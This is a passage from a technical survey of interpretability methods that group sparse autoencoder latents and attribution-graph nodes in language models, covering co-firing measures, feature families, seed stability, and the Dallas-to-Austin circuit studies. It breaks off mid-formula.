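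With all the labels, the test also rewards GGF for grouping patches by object, which it was trained to do. Chang and Krutsylo ran a fairer test, which needs no AI judge, on categories whose labels they had withheld from training. They used separate images to choose the best single block for each withheld category, then counted how many new images of that category it detected, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. GGF detected 66%, supervised vanilla 59% and plain vanilla 57%. GGF still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the coherence scores suggest. The withheld objects could also have appeared, unlabelled, in the training images.

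Guidance makes reconstruction slightly worse. With 4,096 blocks, GGF explained 77% of the variance in the activations, compared with 80% for the vanilla method. But a single block reproduced 43% of an object's contrast, up from 21%.

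## Clustering the latents of a trained sparse autoencoder

Trained SAEs for many language models are free to download, and grouping their latents takes less compute than training a new block dictionary. Grouping latents after training recovered less than blocks did on Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, but it lets researchers study how a whole dictionary is organised.

### How often latents fire together

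Most methods compare latents either by how often they fire together or by the cosine between their decoder directions. The cosine depends only on the SAE's weights, whereas co-firing also depends on the texts. Suppose latents A and B have the following counts over 1,000 passages:

| | B fires | B is silent |
|---|---|---|
| A fires | 60 | 40 |
| A is silent | 20 | 880 |

The phi coefficient is a correlation for yes-or-no data:

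φ = (both × neither − only A × only B) / √(product of the row and column totals)

The row totals are 100 and 900 and the column totals are 80 and 920, so φ = (60 × 880 − 40 × 20)/√(100 × 900 × 80 × 920) = 0.64. φ is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that always fire together.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed rate of co-firing with the rate expected by chance:

PMI = log₂( p(A and B) / (p(A) p(B)) )

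In this example, the pointwise mutual information is log₂(0.06/(0.1 × 0.08)) = 2.9. Jaccard similarity is the number of passages where both latents fire divided by the number where at least one fires, which gives 60/120 = 0.5.

These measures can rank pairs differently:

| Pair | Passages where each fires | Both | Phi | PMI | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 and 80 | 60 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 0.50 |
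| Two rare latents | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 0.33 |
| A general and a specific latent | 400 and 20 | 20 | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

PMI ranks the rare pair first because of a single coincidence. All three measures give the last pair a low score, even though the specific latent never fires without the general one. The length of the passages also matters, because a latent for brackets and a latent for indentation may fire in the same documents but never on the same token.

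### Lobes for code and mathematics

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for very large groups, which they called lobes by analogy with the brain. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of the roughly 16,000 latents in a layer-12 SAE fired in each block of 256 tokens. They then computed a co-firing score for every pair of latents and applied spectral clustering.

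Clustering the latents into two groups gave one that fired mostly on code and mathematics and another that fired mostly on English prose. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five co-firing measures tested.

The clustering did not use the latents' directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether latents in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the latents again by cosine similarity and compared the two partitions using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for unrelated partitions and 1 for identical ones. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. As baselines, they shuffled the cosine cluster labels in the first test and used random directions in the second. The real results exceeded these baselines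 by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively. Of the five measures, phi gave the best match.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the partitions agree. With 16,000 latents, even a weak association can be many standard deviations from chance. Some association is also expected, because a latent fires when the activation points along its encoder direction, which usually resembles its decoder direction. The test also doesn't show that the lobes are separate. If latents varied gradually from code to prose, splitting both similarity matrices in two could still give matching halves.

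### Small clusters in GPT-2 and Gemma

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for much smaller groups by counting how often latents fire on the same token. They linked latents by Jaccard similarity and removed weak links until no connected piece had more than 200 latents. They then applied principal component analysis to the latents' values within a cluster.

One cluster in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central latent fires in every case, while others fire on "one of", "some of" or "all of". The "some of" latent has a higher value than the "all of" latent for "many of", but a lower value for "almost all of", so the values together indicate a quantity that no single latent in the cluster represents. In GPT-2, a cluster of five latents fires inside the web addresses of social media posts, and its values together indicate how far a character is from the start of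 the final part of the address.

These examples are a good reason to interpret some latents jointly, but they don't show how common such clusters are. For Gemma, Clarke and colleagues searched through clusters of five to seven latents for ones they could interpret.

The clusters also depend on the size of the SAE. In GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents and found that clusters became smaller and less common as the dictionary grew. Latents also fired together less often, partly because the average latent fires on fewer tokens in a larger dictionary. If 30 latents are active on each token, the average latent fires on about 1% of tokens in a dictionary of 3,072 but on only 0.06% in a dictionary of 49,152, so two latents are less likely to fire together by chance. But pairs that fired together more often than chance predicts also became less common.

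Sparsity had a similar effect. In a Gemma SAE with about 22 active latents per token instead of 80, the cluster for "of" separated the phrases into more distinct categories, with less mixing of latents. The language model was the same in both cases, so the mixing is at least partly a property of the SAE.

### Feature families and density clustering

A general latent and its specific versions form a hierarchy, which the measures above can miss. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a method to find these hierarchies, which they call feature families. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astrophysics and computer science. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole abstract.

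They divided each pair's co-firing count by how often one of the latents fires. For the general and specific latents in the earlier table, dividing by the specific latent's count gives 20/20 = 1, while their Jaccard similarity is only 0.05. They dropped links with values below 0.1 and built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the strongest links without forming loops. They then pointed each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A family is a parent and all the latents below it. Removing the parents and repeating the process reveals smaller families.

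In astrophysics, children typically fired with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. In computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method makes this pattern more likely because it uses the more frequent latent as the parent and keeps the strongest links.

O'Neill and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to describe each family and then predict which new abstracts would activate it. The median F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.73 and 0.86. However, the families included only latents that already had accurate labels.

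O'Neill and colleagues then tested the families in a search engine for papers. They raised or lowered latents in the embedding of a query, and another language model tried to identify the changed topic from the search results. Changing a family was about as accurate as changing a single latent. Changing a family worked better than rewording the query only when the aim was to play down a topic. They suggest that suppressing a topic requires lowering all its latents, but emphasising it doesn't require raising every specific latent. Families organise the dictionary usefully, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer them to single latents for control.

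Density clustering groups latents by their decoder directions instead of by co-firing. A common algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds regions where many directions lie close together and leaves the latents outside them unassigned. In informal experiments, it assigned fewer than 10% of latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and about 35% at best in GPT-2 Small. Some of the clusters were coherent. One in GPT-2 contained 17 latents for compass directions, and another contained latents for different uses of the word "side". Low coverage may be an advantage, since spectral clustering would have put every latent in some group.

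### Latents that decompose into other latents

All these methods treat latents as the basic parts and groups as combinations of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a dictionary contains a complete set of basic parts and whether those parts are indivisible.

Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller GPT-2 SAE, adding it usually lowers the reconstruction error, so it carries information that the smaller SAE had missed. If the similarity is higher, adding the latent usually raises the error because the SAE now counts the same information twice. Such a latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

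In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of these fires on "make sure". On inputs where it fires, reconstruction error was higher than on other inputs by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. Clustering the smaller SAE's latents is unlikely to recover information that none of them captures well.

Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues use an example of three colours and three shapes to explain how this could happen. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and equally long. The sparsity penalty is then lower for one latent that points straight at "blue square" than for separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if the network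 represents colour and shape separately.

The nine latents are hard to group. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with the other blue latents and with the other squares, and 0 with everything else. Grouping by colour and grouping by shape both give a normalised cut of 1.5, so the directions give no reason to prefer either. Token-level co-firing doesn't help either, because no two of the nine fire together if each input contains one object. If all combinations are also equally common, phi is −0.125 for every pair. The same effect may partly explain why the clusters found by Clarke and colleagues shrank in larger SAEs, where one latent can replace several that used to fire together.

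Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and reconstructed each direction from about four of them on average. For example, it decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

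Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, which makes the task fairly easy. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. But many of the parts closely resembled the latents of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2, and replacing the parts with those latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

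Groups of latents should therefore be allowed to overlap. The Einstein latent belongs with scientists, with German topics and with words starting with E, but a partition would put it in only one of these groups. It also follows that clustering a large dictionary may partly recreate a smaller one. However, the decomposition doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the parts separately, because later layers might respond to the Einstein direction as a whole.

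### Whether latents and groups reappear across seeds

If a different random seed produces different latents, it may also produce different clusters. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Any two shared about 42% of their latents, and about 35% of the latents in an SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Using more latents, or having more of them active at once, reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

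The type of SAE greatly affects how many latents reappear across training runs. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs when the SAE used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. The ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. Training the TopK SAE for longer made its latents more reproducible at first, but about 8% still almost never reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

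Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a latent would reappear, and the same caution seems sensible for cluster labels.

Stable latents tend to have close neighbours. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a latent's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Ranking the two by how often they fire put the stable one higher only 61% of the time. The researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable, because a crowded region might leave room for different choices of direction.

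A latent in a crowded region might match the wrong neighbour in another SAE. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the latents fire. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost none, so most of the matches appear genuine. But the share of stable latents depended heavily on the number of active latents. On Pythia-70m, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active and 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256. Most latents in the SAE with 256 active hardly ever fired, and among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

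Density clustering selects latents in crowded regions, so the latents it groups may be more reproducible than those it leaves out, but this doesn't guarantee that the groups themselves reappear. To see how latents can be unstable while their subspace is stable, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The runs still recovered similar subspaces for the 20, which supports defining groups as subspaces more than as lists of latents.

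Clarke and colleagues clustered latents by co-firing and found groups similar to their "of" group in another layer and in the sparser SAE, which suggests that the group isn't peculiar to one dictionary. A more direct test would be to cluster the latents of SAEs trained from several seeds separately, match latents across the SAEs and measure how well the partitions agree.

### Modules in a model of cells

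Even a group with a clear meaning may not reveal causes. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer that was trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells and whose tokens are genes instead of pieces of text. Each of its 18 layers had an SAE with 4,608 latents, 32 of them active at a time.

Kendiukhov linked latents by PMI, kept the statistically significant links and used the Leiden algorithm to find densely connected groups. This produced 6 to 12 modules per layer, which together contained 96 to 99.5% of the latents that ever fired. Many modules had a clear biological identity. Those in the first layer corresponded to cell division, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control and the cell's internal skeleton.

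An algorithm that divides a connected graph into a few large communities will cover most of the graph, so the high coverage is not strong evidence for the modules. Kendiukhov raises the same problem for latents that no biological database could explain. At least 95% of them shared a module with latents that had an explanation, but with so few modules this was nearly unavoidable.

The modules were also barely visible in the decoder directions. Cosines for pairs in the same module and pairs in different modules differed by only 0.075 standard deviations. Gemma's lobes may be more distinct, but this result shows why effect size matters as well as statistical significance.

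To test whether the latents captured causal relationships, Kendiukhov used data from experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time. The test covered 100 genes, including 48 that encode transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. For each gene, Kendiukhov passed 20 altered cells through Geneformer and recorded which latents responded differently than in untreated cells. If the model had learned which genes a transcription factor regulates, the latents that changed should be associated with its known targets.

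At least one latent changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. This might have been because the SAE's training data covered only one type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained another SAE on several tissues. Its latent changes matched the known targets for 5 of the 48, but none of these were among the original 3, which suggests chance variation more than a real improvement.

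The test could have missed some regulatory knowledge, because only 2.5 latents changed per gene on average and the database of known targets is incomplete. Still, the low score is consistent with a model that has learned which genes are active together but not which genes control others. For example, many genes become active when a cell divides, so latents for those genes can form a coherent module even if none of the genes regulates the others.

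A module could be a causal unit inside Geneformer even if it doesn't reflect causes in the cell, because the model could still use that group of latents to make predictions. Kendiukhov removed 50 latents one at a time. The median latent affected predictions for the genes matching its label 2.4 times as much as predictions for other genes. In scGPT, a similar model, the ratio was about 1, although that experiment used placeholder values for gene activity. Latents may fire together because they respond to the same circumstances, yet affect the output independently. Kendiukhov did not test this by removing whole modules.

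## Grouping the nodes of a circuit: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers can use an attribution graph to group a model's parts by their role instead of by which parts fire together. The graph covers one answer to one prompt, and its links record how much each part contributed to the others and to the answer. Researchers have tried several ways of grouping its nodes on nearly the same prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". The prompt is convenient because the answer seems to need an intermediate step, Texas, that the prompt doesn't mention.

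### From a prompt to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build these graphs. They first train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP neurons. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

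Replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer test model with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back as separate nodes, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, so the graph can show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why it moved.

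With these parts fixed, the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The link from node s to node t has the weight

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the value of s, and w is how fast the input to t rises as s rises. Suppose a "Dallas" latent has the value 3 and its w to a "Texas" latent is 0.5. It contributes 1.5. If the only other contribution is −0.2, the input to the "Texas" latent is 1.3, and the latent fires if this exceeds its threshold.

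About a hundred latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and links that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, too many to read.

### Grouping the nodes by hand

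Many of the remaining nodes have related meanings and similar links, so researchers merge them into supernodes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. They looked at the texts on which each latent fires and formed groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The latents in a "say" group promote a particular output or kind of output.

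The simplified graph has two main paths, along with some shortcuts. In one path, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". In the other, "capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin".

Because the graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups in Claude itself. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". This pattern resembles a double dissociation, although both paths contribute to one answer rather than to separate tasks.

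The researchers also built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a "California" group there. When they inhibited the "Texas" group in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" latents, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than inhibition alone, because damaging an important part of the model could stop Claude from saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it name California's capital.

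Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the intervention holds earlier layers at fixed values, so its effects there have to match the direct links in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications".

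### ADAG: grouping neurons by causes and effects

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents by their decoder directions and by their links, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, using the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as nodes instead of transcoder latents.

ADAG starts from the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. For each neuron at each token, it multiplies the neuron's value by the rate at which the combined score changes with that value. It keeps neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of the total.

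It then describes every remaining neuron with two lists of numbers. The first, the input attribution, gives how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's value. The second, the output contribution, gives how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the five candidate answers. In the Dallas prompt, for example, a neuron might get most of its value from the token "Dallas" and raise the answer "Austin".

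Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of a neuron's value came from tokens further back, which its input attribution includes.

To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine p between their input attributions and the cosine q between their output contributions. It sets negative cosines to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

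similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons therefore count as alike only if both their causes and their effects are similar. If both respond to "Dallas" but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, q may be negative, which makes their similarity zero.

ADAG averages this similarity over all prompts in the dataset where both neurons pass the 0.5% threshold, then applies spectral clustering to the resulting table. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

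Finally, ADAG averages the two lists over the members of each group. One language model writes several descriptions of these averages, and another predicts the numbers from each description. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

### Opposing effects and blurred borders

Averaging can hide what the members of a group do. If one neuron adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and another subtracts 2, their average is +0.5, which looks like a weak push towards "Austin". Arora and colleagues therefore counted the pairs of neurons in each group that had opposite effects on every candidate answer. They compared ADAG with k-means applied directly to the neurons' lists.

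| | ADAG, 16 groups | k-means, 16 groups | ADAG, 64 groups | k-means, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing pairs | 0.1% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Variation in group size | 0.34 | 2.97 | 0.39 | 4.16 |

ADAG also produced groups of much more even size. Its low rate of opposing pairs is partly due to its design, which gives such pairs a similarity of zero, while k-means has no such rule. The measure is also lenient, because two neurons that oppose each other on "Austin" but agree on another candidate don't count as opposing. An average can therefore still hide a disagreement about the answer that matters most.

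The harmonic mean was not essential with 16 groups. An ordinary mean, rescaled to avoid negative values, gave 0.2% opposing pairs and a slightly higher silhouette score of 0.09. The harmonic mean was clearly better with 64 groups, where the ordinary mean gave 1.5% opposing pairs and a silhouette score of 0.04.

The silhouette score measures how well the groups are separated. For each neuron, let a be its average distance from the other members of its group and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The score is the average over all neurons of

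(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 for compact, well-separated groups and near 0 for neurons on a border. A neuron with a = 0.93 and b = 1 scores 0.07, so it is only 7% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. With an average of 0.07, most of the 16 groups probably have no clear borders, although a few could still be distinct. The neurons' roles may vary gradually, in which case choosing a different number of groups would move the borders.

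The score rises to 0.19 with 64 groups, which is still low. Arora and colleagues used 64 groups for their final analysis of the capitals and 20 for another dataset. Groups without clear borders can usefully summarize a circuit, but they are weak evidence that the network itself contains separate modules.

### Labels and steering

Arora and colleagues also tested the descriptions on eight groups made by hand for the Dallas circuit. An expert and a language model each described the groups from the same information. For input attributions, predictions based on their descriptions correlated about equally well with the real values, at 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the model. For output contributions, the model did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. However, its score came from the best of 20 descriptions, and ADAG scores descriptions on the same prompts it uses to write them. The comparison shows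 that automatic descriptions can summarise a group well, but it doesn't show that they would predict the group's behaviour on new prompts.

Steering partly supported the labels. Switching off most of the 64 groups hardly changed Llama's answer, but a few groups had effects that fitted their descriptions. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" made "Austin" much less likely and "Oklahoma" more likely. Without a group for the first token of capital cities, Llama answered "Texas". Switching off a group that inhibits southern capitals made "Austin" slightly more likely.

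Another experiment used prompts that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice. Steering could make such answers much more common or prevent them. One of the groups whose removal prevented them seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general, so even stopping the harmful answers completely didn't show that the group was specific to medical advice.

### Swapping states with random controls

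Arora and colleagues compared the steered model with the unsteered one. Birardi and Paulo used a harder test in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026), comparing each group with random groups of the same size. They worked with a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B.

The method, probe prompting, tests each latent on four or five additional prompts that a language model writes. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". One latent fired on "is" in the original prompt. In the probes, it fired on "is", "the" and "as", but always shortly before the word "capital", so the method labelled it "Say (capital)" rather than a detector of the word "is".

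Fixed rules assign each latent one of four roles, such as detecting a word or promoting an output. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, these rules put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Say (capital)" and "Say (Austin)". About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through the grouped latents. The figure was 30% for a public hand-annotated version, which used only 21 latents.

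Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one state for another. They suppressed the groups for the original state and amplified the corresponding groups for the new one. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new capital. Each random control used latents from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number in each layer as the labelled groups. They repeated the test on three other tasks with an unstated intermediate step.

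| Task | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the latents with the most influence in the graph also worked poorly, with 4.2% success on the capitals. Neither group size nor influence can therefore explain why choosing latents by their labels worked better.

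The percentages for labelled groups are the best results from many attempts. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of the city, state and capital groups and, where the default strength failed, searched for a better one. They also searched over strengths for the random groups, but tried only three selections of latents. With all three labelled groups at the default strength, 31.5% of swaps succeeded, compared with 0.2% for the random groups before the search, so the advantage remains large without this tuning. Leaving out the city groups raised success from 31.5% to 43.6%, perhaps because those latents mainly represent what the prompt contains and contribute less to producing the answer.

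The controls also weaken the evidence from inhibition. In three of the four tasks, random groups suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but rarely produced the intended new answer. A drop in the probability of "Austin" is therefore poor evidence for a label unless random groups cause a smaller drop. The switch to "Sacramento" is much harder to explain as general damage.

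Some failures showed that a label was too broad. After one swap intended to produce Topeka, the capital of Kansas, Gemma named Hutchinson, another city in Kansas. The latents in the "Kansas" group may have represented cities in the state without distinguishing the capital.

### A language model as the annotator

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They give GPT-5 mini five texts on which a latent fires, along with the tokens the latent promotes and suppresses, and ask it to describe the latent briefly. GPT-5 mini then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents and forms groups. It adds the remaining latents in batches, then merges or removes groups. Annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours. This method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 latents.

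They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, all from Gemma-2-2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and tried to pick the group's member from ten descriptions of latents. It succeeded 67% of the time for human-made groups, 81% for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential latents, and 22% for random groups. In another test, it tried to identify which five of ten texts activated a member of the group. It scored 82% for both the human-made and automatic groups, and 55% for random groups.

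The text test is the fairer comparison. The other test used descriptions like the ones from which GPT-5 mini formed its groups, which gave those groups an advantage over the ones people formed from a wider range of information. The results support the claim that automatic groups are about as easy to interpret as human ones, but not that they are easier.

Of 100 prompts similar to the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97. Doubling the values in these groups made the correct answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely.

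The method does not use a latent's layer, its links to other nodes or where it fires in the prompt. It could therefore put two "Texas" latents in one group even if one promotes "say Austin" and the other inhibits it. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had already found.

### The analyst's expectations

Anyone who reads the Dallas prompt expects to find Texas in the graph, so a plausible "Texas" group may reflect that expectation instead of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit those results. The cases were still selected, since they picked examples that looked interesting before running the experiments.

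Automation doesn't necessarily remove the expectation either. Patel and colleagues show GPT-5 mini the prompt and the model's three most likely answers. GPT-5 mini can presumably infer that Dallas is in Texas, so it is likely to look for a "Texas" group. The 97 successes out of 100 are therefore less convincing than the interventions on those groups. Patel and colleagues found that the method had missed suitable latents in two of the three failures, and that the third graph contained none. GPT-5 mini did not invent the expected group in that third graph, but one case is little evidence.

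Probe prompting also starts with a list of concepts that the analyst expects, because the language model needs them to write the additional prompts. Its rules at least let other researchers trace each assignment to a numerical threshold. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot graphs and fixed them before the main experiment. When they clustered the underlying measurements without the rules, the best number of groups was between 8 and 13, depending on the method, rather than four. The four roles matched a division into four clusters moderately well, so they are a reasonable simplification, but the data do not show that four is the right number.

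Birardi and Paulo tested the groups more directly on the Dallas graph by trying to change the answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to Austin. They used the same automatic groups to suppress the original state and varied only the latents they amplified. Amplifying their own Dallas groups worked for 40 of the 49 states, and amplifying the groups that people had made worked for 38. No swap succeeded when they kept the human selection of latents but shuffled the labels, which is good evidence that the labels assigned the latents to useful roles.

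The human groups also had the advantage of needing fewer amplified latents, an average of four per attempt compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. Many of the latents in the automatic groups may therefore be unnecessary for this test, even if they have the right meaning.

ADAG's groups depend less on the analyst's expectations, because the method clusters neurons using only numerical contributions, before labelling them. The analyst still chooses the prompts, the number of groups and which results to examine.

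### Groups that recur across prompts

Latents grouped into a supernode for one prompt may not belong together in another. Ameisen and colleagues accept this as part of the method. In a prompt about an acronym, they grouped three latents for the word "digital" because only the word's first letter mattered there. They also put a latent in a "Michael Jordan" group even though it fires more strongly on "synergy". In a prompt about business, that latent would presumably belong in a different group.

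The swaps show that some groups have the same role in more than one prompt. The "California" latents from the Oakland prompt led Claude to answer "Sacramento" in the Dallas prompt, and many of Birardi and Paulo's swaps moved groups between prompts in the same way. But the prompts in each task had nearly the same wording. ADAG also averages the similarity between neurons over many prompts, but if two neurons appear together in only one prompt, their similarity depends on that prompt alone.

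Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, look for groups that recur. To do this, they compare SAE latents from different layers, whose decoder directions belong to different activation spaces. They represent each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by the latent's value on each token. Each token is represented by its concatenated activations from all layers, so all latents can be compared in the same space.

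The distance between two latents is the least movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other, where each move counts as the weight moved times the distance it travels. Finding this minimum is called optimal transport. Suppose latent A has half its weight on token p and half on q, while latent B has half on p and half on r. The weight on p can stay where it is. If q and r are 0.4 apart, moving the other half gives a distance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Latents that fire on different tokens can therefore be close if the model represents those tokens similarly.

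Cao and colleagues used these distances to compress 200 circuits. They tested each group by having a language model describe half of its members and then try to pick out the other half from a mixture with outsiders. With 50 nodes in five groups on Gemma-2-2B, the language model's accuracy was 0.60 for groups made by optimal transport, 0.58 for groups made by a language model, and 0.52 for groups based on the cosine between decoder directions. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap. On GPT-2, optimal transport and cosine both scored 0.69. With 200 nodes in 20 groups, the circuits were too large for the language model to group. Optimal transport scored highest on both models at that size, but it led the next-best method by only about 0.02.

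On the Dallas prompt, the method produced groups similar to those in the public human-made version, including one for Texas. It also found a step involving government and US courts between Texas and "Austin". The accuracy test measures whether a group's members share a meaning, so it provides no evidence that this extra step helps produce the answer.

To find recurring groups, Cao and colleagues compressed several circuits for similar tasks and counted how often each pair of latents ended up in the same group. They clustered the latents by these counts and called the clusters "modular feature groups". In circuits for continuing a numbered sequence, one group responded to opening brackets and another contained latents that detect a repeated pattern, such as a latent that fires on "03" when "02" has appeared earlier.

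These examples are plausible, but a group's recurrence is weak evidence here that it has the same function each time. The distance between two latents depends on the texts where they fire and not on the circuit, so close latents will tend to share a group wherever both appear. Recurrence would be more informative if the groups came from a method such as ADAG, applied to separate circuits, because its similarities depend on what the neurons do in each prompt. Swapping the group between differently worded prompts could then test whether it keeps its effect.

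## Groups of neurons in language models

An attribution graph describes one prompt that a researcher has chosen, so the groups in it may have no role in other prompts. Shilov and colleagues, who found the six neurons for "an", instead ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and searched for MLP neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They call these groups neuron communities, and worked out what each one does only after finding it.

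### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Superposition suggests that single neurons make poor units, and groups of neurons might have the same problem. Several results from 2026 are more encouraging. Besides the work by Arora and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, Shilov and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out base-10 addition, a mechanism the model reuses for questions about hours, months and weekdays. They also cite Tigges and colleagues, who wrote short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model and could predict from these descriptions when the neurons fire strongly. Both papers share authors with the one on communities, so they are not entirely independent support.

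A circuit can consist of few neurons even if none of them has a single clear meaning. Each neuron may also take part in many other circuits, and then the group identifies the circuit's function better than any single neuron does. Sparsity is therefore as much a reason to study groups of neurons as individual ones.

### How the communities are found

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues gave every MLP neuron the score

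|h · ∂log p/∂h|

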